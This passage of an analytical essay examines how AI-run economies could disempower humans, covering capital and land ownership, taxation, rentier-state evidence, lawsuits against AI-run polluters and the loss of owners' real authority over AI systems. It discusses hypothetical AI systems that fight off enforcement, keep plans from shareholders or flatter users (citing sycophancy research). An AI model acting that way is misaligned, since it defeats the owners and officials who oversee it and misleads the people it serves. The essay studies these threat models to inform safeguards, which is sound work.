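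| Natural resources' share of income | Cost of food, housing and energy | Spending money if the fund keeps its full share of all capital | Spending money if it keeps a tenth of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | $475,000 | $47,500 |
| 20% | $90,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $210,000 | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| 90% | $370,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

While natural resources take 5 percent of income, the owner can afford the necessities whether the fund keeps its full share of the world's capital or only a tenth of that share. With the full share, the fund falls short once resources take about 54 percent of income, and with a tenth, it falls short at about 9 percent. If industry brought three times as much land and minerals into use, these thresholds would rise to about 77 and 22 percent. Energy, for example, should stay affordable while companies can still put solar panels on empty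 desert, but electricity and bread will both become expensive once panels, factories and wheat compete for the same land.

A small investor's share of capital would probably shrink. Trammell and Patel expect people who save more to outgrow those who spend, and they note that the fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. If a fund grew by 60 percent a year while the world's capital doubled every year, the fund's share would fall to 48 percent of its original size after the economy had grown tenfold, and to 11 percent after it had grown a thousandfold. The fund's owner would become much richer, but the price of land would rise faster than the fund.

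Owning natural resources gives better protection. On the same assumptions, a fund that held land and minerals as well as companies, in proportion to their value, would provide about $429,000 a year if it kept its full share. That would just cover the $410,000 that necessities would cost if all income went to owners of natural resources. Real index funds fall in between, since they include some oil, mining and property companies. Someone who owned a house, enough farmland and a few solar panels could largely ignore the prices. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house currently buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

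This example leaves out taxes and the wear on equipment. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) found it hard to keep track of these and the many other factors in Trammell and Patel's essay. Taxes matter most to the person with the farmland.

### Losing land to a tax

A government can take most of the value of land while leaving the owner with the title. Trammell and Patel explain that land is good to tax because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land and landlords can't move it abroad. The tax can take almost all the rent, although nobody would want to own land if it took more.

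Suppose a retired couple lives on a plot that a data-center company would rent for $100,000 a year. A tax of 90 percent of the rental value would cost them $90,000 a year, even though the land earns them nothing while they live on it. They would still own it, but unless they were rich they would have to sell it or rent it out. A buyer would face the same tax, and so would pay only about a tenth of the untaxed price.

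If the government divided the revenue equally among its citizens, the couple might still come out ahead, and people who had never owned anything certainly would. But what happens to the couple depends on how the government spends the money, and their title to the plot gives them no control over that.

Taxing machines and factories is harder because investors can build elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, the low-tax holdings would become twice as large as the high-tax ones in around a decade at a 5 percent return, and in less than a year at a 100 percent return. In a fast-growing economy, then, competition for investment would push governments to tax companies lightly and land heavily, which would favor the fund owner over the couple.

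Governments could also tax AI systems that earn their own income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare this to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. Taking less now leaves more to grow and tax later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present. The revenue could support people who own neither shares nor land.

### Owning land but not the air above it

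If AI respects the owners' titles, their funds keep paying and their taxes are low, they can collect dividends and keep others off their land, but they can't keep the air above it cool or clean. A factory can heat the atmosphere from its own site without taking anyone's shares or trespassing on anyone's land. Owners could sue over the damage, but closing one company out of a thousand would hardly reduce the heat.

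Assadi's argument doesn't apply to this kind of harm. AIs that saw someone rob humans might worry about their own savings. But machines don't breathe or eat, so if other companies overheated the planet, they could expect little harm to themselves beyond higher cooling costs.

If the index fund grows by 60 percent a year while the economy doubles every year, and natural resources still receive only 5 percent of income, then after ten years the fund's owner has about two and a half times the price of food, housing and energy. If energy use has also doubled every year, industry by then gives off enough waste heat to warm the Earth by about 12°C, and large regions are becoming too hot for people to survive in.

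## Would courts and elections still protect people who supply no labor or force?

Even an investor with high returns cannot keep the atmosphere cool, because that requires a limit on what every factory releases. In a democracy, people could vote for such a limit and sue companies that broke it, but only if officials kept serving people whose work, taxes and military service they no longer needed.

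Kulveit and colleagues doubt that officials would still protect people who supply no labor or force. They argue that states look after their citizens largely because states depend on them. A government needs skilled people to run the economy, taxpayers to fund its spending and soldiers to defend it, and even a dictator needs humans to staff the secret police. They think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because every state so far has had it.

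### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Most governments now rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so they gain when people become more educated and productive. If AI systems did most of the work, most of their revenue would come from the profits on that work, and spending on schools would no longer pay for itself.

Automation would also change who enforces the government's orders. If a government badly mistreats the groups that supply its soldiers and police, it risks a coup, or a revolt that the army does nothing to stop. Individual officers can refuse an order to shoot. A government with autonomous weapons would not have to rely on people who might have family in the crowd, and it could use AI surveillance to find the organizers of a protest before the protest began.

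Human officials now use their own judgment when they write, interpret and apply the law. If AI systems drafted the statutes and decided the cases, the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI help.

Governments would have reasons to automate anyway. AI administrators could work around the clock, would cost less in the long run, and wouldn't take bribes or build power bases of their own. A country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue, though politicians might increasingly rely on AI advice about which laws to pass.

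The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this "shifts the burden" because people would depend on the state's payments, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. People would have less economic influence over the government, which would also gain a way to punish them.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a more specific account of the conflict in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said governments can tolerate protests today partly because most people have to go to work. He thinks a state would collapse if 30 or 40 percent of its population had nothing else to do and it let them all agitate freely. Wiblin saw a tension here, because the same people are supposed to be losing their political power. Duvenaud replied that the government would take away their freedoms because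 they could make trouble. His answer assumes that the government would win this conflict, which depends on the automated police.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Their title refers to the "resource curse," the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They think powerful institutions look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces human labor would remove the financial reason. Governments would then rely on taxes from AI companies, and any country that used those taxes to pay for a basic income might fall behind countries that didn't.

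Drago and Laine would take it as a sign of the curse if corporate taxes' share of government revenue rose toward the share that oil supplies in Norway, about 30 percent, or Saudi Arabia, 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

*The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about poverty and political weakness. When a reader complained in an online discussion that it did not mention extinction, a co-author replied that its arguments also apply to lesser catastrophes and that most of its intended readers were not on that forum.

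A government that loses a reason to help people doesn't necessarily gain a reason to harm them. Drago and Laine's second reason can also survive without human labor, since a president who needs votes to stay in office has to please voters whether or not they work. Retired people don't earn wages or fight in wars, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and medical care, partly because retirees vote. But workers also have reasons to support this spending, because they expect to grow old and many have parents who depend on a pension. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no working majority to take their side.

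People whose labor is no longer needed would lose their power as voters only if someone canceled, rigged or ignored an election and got away with it. Automated police would make that easier if they obeyed whoever holds office. They could make it harder if their makers built them to refuse illegal orders, since they would refuse every time, while human soldiers sometimes obey. Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments would no longer be restrained by their need for people's labor and force. Whether automated police would restrain them instead depends on whose instructions the machines follow.

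The United States is still far from the economy they describe. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of its gross domestic income, although that share has fallen since its peak around 1970.

The decline in labor's share began long before today's AI, so it isn't evidence that AI is replacing workers. It also doesn't show that workers earned less, because a smaller share of a growing economy can be a larger sum. The figure leaves out the earnings of self-employed people. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of US output at around 60 percent for over a century, but they used a broader measure, so the difference between their figure and this one doesn't imply a ten-point fall. Labor's share of national income also doesn't measure how much a government depends on its people. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, although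 some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains.

### What oil money does to governments

A government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing its people much, so countries with oil offer a partial test of the argument. Political scientists call such countries "rentier states."

The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is fairly strong. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter, though it varied between regions and types of institutions.

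The best-known challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that countries with oil differ from other countries in lasting ways, which earlier researchers had mistaken for effects of the oil. Using data going back to 1800 and adjusting for these differences, they found no evidence that oil holds back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times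 the rate of those producing at least $500. Having oil in the ground seems to have mattered much less than whether the government collected the money from it. By analogy, AI profits should make a government less dependent on its citizens only where the government can collect those profits.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on an index of electoral democracy had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition began to increase around the peak, and government revenue began to fall a year after it. The average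 score in the sample was 37 out of 100, and the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Other events around the time of the peaks could have caused these changes, but that is less likely because Andersen and colleagues found no sign of a change before production fell.

An experiment in Indonesia, described by Ross, gives some support to the idea that taxes make citizens more demanding. Researchers assigned 1,863 villagers to different conditions, and those in the "taxation" condition monitored public officials more closely, while those in the "windfall" condition did not. If the same holds in an automated economy, people who pay no taxes might watch their government less carefully even if they could still vote it out.

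Oil has done less damage to countries that were already democratic. Some researchers have found that it makes democracies more stable, others have found no effect, and a few think it harms only the poorer or weaker ones. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries peaked, with a weighted mixture of similar countries that had no such peak. Democracy levels averaged 8 percent lower than the comparison implied, but they did not change significantly in India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic. Drago and Laine describe the paper as a study of what happens when countries discover oil, but its main results concern the point when new discoveries start to dwindle, which is a less direct comparison with the arrival of AI.

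Norway is Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway also still depends on its workers. If oil supplies 30 percent of government revenue, much of the other 70 percent comes from Norwegians who work. Norway therefore shows that a good government can handle a large windfall, but not how that government would act if it didn't need its workers.

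Autocracies vary a great deal too. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

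Even the government of Equatorial Guinea did not kill off its population. But neglect would be more dangerous in the production web. A farmer whom the state ignores can still grow food if he has clean water. If industry is ruining the air and water, people will die unless the government stops it.

Oil states have also always needed human soldiers, police and officials. Their history shows what can happen when a government no longer needs to tax its people, but very little about what happens when it doesn't need them to keep order either. Removing both kinds of dependence could have a much larger effect. Oil can also run out, which gives a ruler a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, whereas AI, as Drago and Laine point out, won't run out.

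### Soldiers and the vote

The history of military service is a closer test of what happens when a state stops needing people to fight. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railroads made mass armies possible in the 19th century, while long-range precision weapons made them less desirable in the late 20th.

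Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption, 1816–2023* summarizes the theory that cheap rifles led to mass conscription, which pressured governments to give ordinary men more rights. That pressure weakened once tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete.

The statistical evidence supports a narrower version of this claim. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, found that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. They found no link between conscription and any other kind of democratization. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found robust evidence that fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote, and some evidence that war did too.

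If rulers granted the vote because they feared their people or needed them as soldiers, they might take it back once those reasons were gone, but so far they mostly haven't. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and many European countries dropped theirs after the Cold War, but none took the vote away from the men they no longer drafted. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without drafting them or fighting a major war.

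These cases show that a right can outlast the need that produced it, at least for several decades, but not that it could outlast every such need. Countries without a draft still depend on volunteer soldiers and need nearly everyone else to work. Fear of revolution may also have kept protecting the vote after conscription ended, and automated police would weaken that fear.

### Why cheap goods would not protect a polluter

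In Critch's scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the courts fail for a different reason. The companies satisfy antitrust law's consumer welfare standard by selling plenty of goods cheaply. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes this standard as the view that a merger doesn't harm consumers unless prices rise or quality falls. Crane (2024) dates the US Supreme Court's adoption of such a standard to 1979.

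A stricter antitrust test might not restrain the companies much either. Melamed (2020) writes in *Antitrust Law and Its Critics* that US antitrust law prohibits anticompetitive conduct that leads to more market power than would otherwise exist. A thousand companies can compete fiercely and poison a river without engaging in such conduct. Splitting up the largest ones would not make the river cleaner, and it could make things worse if Critch is right that competition drives the damage.

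But antitrust is only one branch of the law, and courts can rule against a polluter even if its customers pay low prices. Nuisance law lets people sue over activities that unreasonably interfere with their use of their land or with public rights such as clean water. A judge may weigh a factory's usefulness against the harm it does, but low prices are not a complete defense. Environmental statutes also limit what a company may release, whatever it charges.

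A legislature can also pass new laws, including some that would solve a problem Critch raised elsewhere. He suggested that antitrust law could stop competing boards from agreeing to slow down. If a law required all of them to slow down, they could comply without making an agreement with each other. Critch's explanation therefore covers only why one kind of lawsuit would fail, and the story needs other reasons why other legal protections would fail.

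### A town sues forty companies

Suppose 40 AI-run companies each release 5 kilograms of a toxic solvent a day into a river that supplies a town with drinking water. The water is safe to drink with up to 100 kilograms a day, but the companies release 200 in total.

Residents can sue a company that has no human managers. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to hurt them, because releasing pollutants into a river without a permit violates the US Clean Water Act regardless of intent. An organization that isn't a registered company is harder to sue, but American regulators have already sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by software and its members' votes. A judge let the regulators serve the lawsuit through the website's chat box and an online forum. Nobody responded on the organization's behalf, and in 2023 the judge ordered it to pay about $644,000 and take down its website.

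To sue in federal court, the residents need *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant helped cause and that a court order could reduce. People who can't drink their tap water have such an injury, and can prove it without a job or a tax bill. Standing is harder to establish when the harm is global. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring some of the young people suing the US government, but dismissed their case because it thought the plan they wanted was a matter for Congress and the president.

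Each of the 40 companies could argue that it didn't cause the harm. If one stopped completely, the river would still receive 195 kilograms a day, and the water would still be unsafe. California farmers and townspeople faced this argument in the 1880s, when many mines were washing gravel into the same rivers. The gravel buried farms and raised the riverbeds, causing floods. In 1884, a federal judge, Lorenzo Sawyer, ruled that the mining companies were liable even though their waste had mixed, and permanently banned them from dumping it.

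A statute can make causation much easier to prove. Regulators could limit the whole river to 100 kilograms and each company to 2.5. The residents would then need to show only that a company had exceeded its share. The Clean Water Act already has regulators calculate how much of a pollutant a badly polluted river can take and divide that amount among the sources.

But winning the case may not clean up the river. Judges can order a polluter to pay damages and let it carry on. In 1970 New York's highest court let a cement plant near Albany, which had cost more than $45 million to build, keep operating if it paid its neighbors $185,000. Fines can also be too small to matter. The Clean Water Act's maximum penalty is roughly $68,000 a day for each violation, and a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day.

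The residents would therefore want an injunction, a court order to stop or reduce the pollution. A judge might hesitate to close all 40 companies if they also supplied the town's food and electricity. Critch's officials have a similar problem in version 1c, where shutting down the web would mean fighting the people who depend on it. But a judge can order each company to halve its releases without closing any. The judge's willingness to do that would depend partly on the cost of filtering the solvent, which is usually far less than the value of the factory.

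If the companies ignored the order, the judge could impose fines that grew every day, seize their property and send federal marshals to shut off the pipes. Digital currencies would make the fines harder to collect, but the companies couldn't hide their factories or move them quickly. The judge would still depend on the executive branch to enforce the order, as the Cherokees discovered after winning their case in 1832. In Critch's story, people find the facilities too well defended to stop. An AI system that follows the law would let the marshals in, and one that fought them off would probably be misaligned with its owners too, unless they had told it to resist.

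Delay may be the courts' most serious weakness. The state of Georgia sued two copper companies in neighboring Tennessee whose fumes were killing its forests and crops, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1907. But the court did not limit how much sulfur one of the companies could release each day until 1915, when it also appointed a chemist to inspect the works. If the pollution had doubled every year, it would have grown 256-fold over those eight years. Judges can issue temporary orders while a case continues, but they need persuasive evidence early.

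Legislatures also set many of the limits that courts enforce. The Clean Water Act treats heat released into a river as a pollutant, but no US law caps the total heat that industry gives off. People who wanted such a cap would have to elect representatives who would pass it. Companies with enough political influence could get a weak law instead, which could be worse than no law because a statute can block lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act had displaced several states' federal nuisance claims against power companies over carbon dioxide, even though regulators had not yet set emission limits for their plants.

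### Inspectors and judges with AI

In Critch's scenario, regulators lose track of the companies because they are humans trying to follow the dealings of much faster machines. A sceptic can reply that governments would have AI too. AI inspectors could read every sensor on the river, match the solvent to the factory that made it, and check each company's purchases against its reported waste. AI lawyers could represent residents who had no money. If AI helped a court decide Georgia's case in a month instead of eight years, pollution that doubled every year would grow by about 6 percent before the order took effect.

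A company can disguise its accounts, but it has to put the solvent somewhere, and an inspector can test the water without understanding how the factory works. Inspection is also cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a budget of roughly $9 billion, or about 0.03 percent of national output. The same share of an economy ten times as large would pay for ten times as much inspection, and probably far more as AI became cheaper.

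The companies would also use AI to hide their waste, delay their trials and lobby for weaker limits. The strongest objection to the sceptic, though, is that better enforcement protects people only if whoever in government decides which laws to enforce wants to protect them. A government that can use cameras and drones to catch a polluter can also use them to catch the organizer of a protest against pollution. Kulveit and colleagues expect an automated state to fight crime very effectively, and they worry about what else it would do with the same machines.

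A legislature could guard against misuse by placing the inspectors under the courts, publishing their measurements, and requiring the police systems to reject orders that a judge has declared illegal. Voters would have to demand these rules while officials still needed voters for other reasons, but they may have some time. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people could live comfortably for a long period while the machine economy grew, and that he expects the frightening phase to begin when land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce again. He also conceded that keeping humans alive will be very cheap, and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose even a small share of the wealth.

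On that timetable, voters could limit pollution before anyone had much to gain by breaking the limits, and AI inspectors could enforce them from the start. The limits would be tested later, when companies wanted the last of the farmland and asked the legislature to repeal them. By then, most voters could not oppose the repeal by threatening to strike or joining an army of their own.

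## Could owners and officials keep their titles and lose control?

Legislators who voted to repeal the pollution limits would breathe the same air as everyone else, and so would the directors and shareholders of the companies that asked for the repeal. Even if ordinary voters had lost their leverage, these people would have the legal authority to stop the destruction and a personal reason to use it. Assuming none of them wants to die and no rivalry keeps them from acting, the production web could kill them only if they failed to see the danger, or if they had lost *effective control*, the practical ability to change what a company or government does, while keeping the titles that are supposed to confer it.

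The critic in the 2025 debate over the paper by Kulveit and colleagues thought neither owners nor officials were likely to lose control this way as long as each AI system was aligned with the person it worked for. He expected people to ask capable AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a country, and to reject any arrangement that would leave humans with no power. In his view, nobody in charge of an organization would hand it to an AI devoted to the organization's mission instead of to the people in charge, because that would be a "crazily disempowering move." Directors would at least insist that the AI running their company be honest with them, and they could vote for a change if things began to go badly. If a few organizations strayed anyway, other people's advisers would notice, and courts could restrain those organizations. Even if some kept what they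 had taken, they would hold only part of the world's resources.

None of this requires people to cooperate. Shareholders who each care only about their own power will still vote against a structure that takes it away. The critic admitted that if everyone sought power and did enough damage to everyone else along the way, they could all end up with almost nothing, though he saw no plausible case of this. He also expected some people to seize power by deceiving others about whom their AI served. But he thought very powerful people would ask for advice at some point before their own organizations had deluded them.

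Human ownership could prevent extinction even if it doesn't protect most people's power. If a few thousand owners keep control of enough industry and want the planet to stay habitable, the air will still be breathable for everyone else, though they may be powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar view of income. Even if most people own little, some humans will still own capital, and superhuman AI can invest it for them unless misaligned AI sabotages the investments.

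### Leaders who already serve their institutions

One of the paper's co-authors replied that the critic overestimated how much control individuals have even now. Chief executives and prime ministers pursue some aims of their own and avoid flagrantly harming shareholders or citizens. But they also serve the needs of the institution they nominally lead, such as a company's growth or a state's power, in return for status, money and a share of the power. The co-author thought this exchange was mostly unconscious, so leaders sincerely believe that whatever the institution needs is best. Organizations, not individuals, build and deploy most AI. If that AI is aligned with organizations that serve people much less well than they seem to, people could lose power while the organizations keep it.

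The critic agreed that aligning every AI with something like a charity's mission statement would be dangerous. But he pointed out that a company's stated mission is to benefit its shareholders, and that killing them would not do so.

Owners can hold legal title to a company without having much control over it. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classified 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by their managers, who often held very little stock. Shares in these companies were spread among too many people for any one owner to direct the company.

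Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled how this happens. A boss has *formal authority*, the right to decide, but a subordinate may have *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, but a boss who knows much less will usually approve whatever the subordinate recommends, for fear of choosing something worse.

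Let *B* be the boss's gain from her favorite project and *E* the probability that she learns enough to choose it herself. Let *e* be the probability that the subordinate learns enough to recommend a project. He recommends his own favorite, which on average is worth a fraction α of *B* to her. Before subtracting the cost of her research, her expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The benefit of slightly more research is therefore proportional to 1 − *e*α, which is 0.52 for a human manager with *e* = 0.6 and α = 0.8, and about 0.06 for an AI with *e* = 0.99 and α = 0.95. A director with a capable and well-aligned AI has about a ninth as much reason to study the company's affairs, so she may sensibly stop. If she then has a 5 percent chance of learning enough to choose for herself, she still gets 94 percent of *B*, but this drops to 33 percent if α falls to 0.3 and she doesn't notice.

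The director can lose control this way without a coup or foolishness, and the loss does her very little harm as long as the AI shares her aims. The critic's argument can still hold if boards approve everything, provided that someone would find out if the AI's aims changed.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overworked bosses, urgent decisions and divided ownership. Divided ownership matters because an investor with a ten-thousandth of a company's shares does all the work of looking into its affairs but receives only a ten-thousandth of the benefit. The production web would have all these conditions in an extreme form. But Aghion and Tirole's model can't represent a board that approves a project that would kill its members, because it assumes that each side's favorite project also brings the other side some gain.

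Shareholders today do well despite their lack of control. The large American companies in the S&P 500 index paid out roughly $1.6 trillion in dividends and share buybacks in 2024, though few recipients could have named a director. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper admitted having little sense of what their own stocks were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. Another participant replied that companies still act fairly closely in line with their shareholders' interests, and that people are happy to buy shares.

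Owners can also regain control when they care enough. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board against management's wishes. This was possible because the large shareholders still had votes that counted.

The comparison has one serious weakness. Human managers may cheat shareholders out of money, but both need air, water and food, so owners have never had to check whether a chief executive wanted the planet to stay habitable. An AI chief executive has no body to protect, so any concern it has for human survival must come from its training or its instructions.

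### Kings and aristocrats

David Duvenaud made two historical comparisons in his interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. English kings once held absolute power but became figureheads with little freedom to act. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud fears that humans could become a "useless head of state" for a machine economy they don't understand.

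The aristocrats are a poor match for the shareholders of the production web. The aristocrats missed out because they owned farmland when the profits were coming from factories, whereas the shareholders in Critch's story own the factories. The comparison better fits people whose wealth is in houses or older companies, since they could keep everything they own and still end up with a tiny share of the economy.

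Kings are a closer match, since they did lose control of the institutions they headed. However, power passed to ministers, parliaments and voters, all of them human. The British monarch now has almost no say in government and still receives more than £100 million a year in public money, but France's revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. Whether a figurehead lived depended on what the people who had taken power wanted. The comparison makes it plausible that shareholders could become figureheads, but extinction would also require power to pass to something that doesn't care whether any human lives.

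### Whose adviser is it?

The advice argument assumes that people will have AI systems that serve them personally. The co-author who described leaders as servants of their institutions doubted that any developer seriously aims to build such systems. Developers publish documents describing whom their systems should serve, so readers can check this.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" (mainly businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

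OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Spec. Its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that, but only within boundaries OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

So the co-author is right that these developers don't aim to make an AI that answers to one person alone, but they also don't aim to make one that serves an institution at people's expense.

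A company in the production web would be the operator of its own AI, and whoever wrote the AI's instructions would speak for the company. Owning shares would not make a shareholder one of that AI's principals. She could ask an AI adviser of her own whether a planned reorganization would make her vote worthless, but it would have access only to what the company had made public. The company's AI would have access to the plans and would probably have instructions to keep them confidential. Her adviser could therefore be perfectly aligned with her and still miss the danger. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving shareholders the right to ask a company's AI certain questions and get honest answers.

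If a thousand companies ran on models from three developers, and the models' priority for oversight meant the developers could still correct them, a locked-out board could ask a developer for help. The boards would then be less likely to all lose control at once, but a power grab by someone inside a developer would be more dangerous. Neither effect would apply to companies running models whose weights anyone can download and modify.

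Governments might also forbid AI from giving the most useful kinds of advice. In the comment thread, the same co-author imagined asking a wise AI about the loss of human power. The AI confirms that the danger is real and says that avoiding it would take massive government reform. It adds that it can't legally help destabilize the government, and offers mental health advice instead. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that officials might keep AI that does whatever they tell it to, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions." He noted that everyone agrees AI shouldn't help terrorists, but that a government could extend the same restriction to people organizing an effective protest.

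Anthropic's constitution is meant to guard against part of this. In it, the company asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as human soldiers and officials can refuse. But a company can fail to achieve the aims of such a document, and a government could commission military systems with other rules.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who doubts that gradual disempowerment would follow if AI were well aligned, proposes a legal remedy in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). AI developers would have to give outside companies deep access to their models, including the means to train them further. These companies would compete to adapt a model to each customer's interests, and the arrangement would avoid the security risks of releasing the weights to everyone. A shareholder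 could then choose an AI adviser that neither the developer nor the company she partly owns had shaped. The plan wouldn't help people whose government outlawed such advisers, and someone would still have to check that the outside companies were honest.

Restricted advice is a serious threat to ordinary citizens, but it does not fully explain extinction. The officials who imposed the restrictions would presumably keep unrestricted advisers for themselves, so they would learn that the atmosphere was heating up and have an AI willing to help them stop it.

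A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi's review of the paper, argued that the right kind of AI would solve the problem directly. It would act as an extension of its user and accept correction, more like prosthetic legs than like someone carrying the user in a sedan chair. He conceded that research on such systems is still conceptual. Greenblatt agreed, but noted that the paper takes a different view.

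One of the authors confirmed this and gave an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely take their side and can see that the city will want the forest. But the representatives can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves, so they gradually lose influence. Companies bid for the land and the government taxes it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell. The author was unsure about all this.

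The analogy seems apt for people who own little except land, but it fits the owners of the production web less well, because the companies creating the wealth are supposed to work for them. The owners' representatives would be the rich ones in the city. The analogy would apply to the owners only if AI systems that served no human earned more than those that did.

### Would people take the advice?

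Another reply is that even if everyone has an AI adviser, some people may not want to hear its advice. One commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom," under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wise. People want incompatible things. A director may want to live to 90, but also to avoid conflict with her colleagues, protect her beliefs and not think too hard about disasters. If she tells her AI to stop discussing the atmosphere and it complies, it satisfies one of these other wishes at the expense of her wish to live to 90.

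The commenter used this to argue against Christiano, who had treated the owners' deaths as evidence that their AI was misaligned. The commenter argued that an AI could follow someone's preferences as well as possible and the person could still die, because contradictory preferences cannot all be satisfied.

A developer could train the AI to give more weight to wishes that people would endorse on reflection. The director's wish to stay alive would outweigh her wish to avoid an awkward meeting. But, as the commenter pointed out, the wisdom would come from the developer, and the AI would be steering people by design. Someone who wanted humans to stay in control might object to that too. Competition might also favor advisers that leave their customers' beliefs alone.

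Another participant thought ordinary instructions could handle the worst cases, since people can order an AI not to interpret their values in a way that gets them killed. A third, applying some of Christiano's earlier reasoning about people who care only about the short term, suggested that if one person in a hundred takes AI advice properly, humans might keep a hundredth of the influence they could have had, and those who listened could help the others. That would be an enormous loss, but a hundredth of an economy a hundred times as large as today's equals everything the world now produces, which would easily feed everyone. It might not protect the atmosphere, because a group with 1 percent of the influence can't impose a limit on everyone else.

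Experiments suggest that people readily follow AI advice, at least on personal matters. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had participants in Britain talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. About three-quarters later said they had followed its advice. They got no lasting benefit compared with people who had talked about their hobbies, so people's willingness to follow advice doesn't show that they can tell whether it is good.

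Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more. If directors choose their advisers the same way, they may replace one that warns them with one that reassures them. The critic's argument depends on people asking for advice and also keeping an adviser whose answers they dislike.

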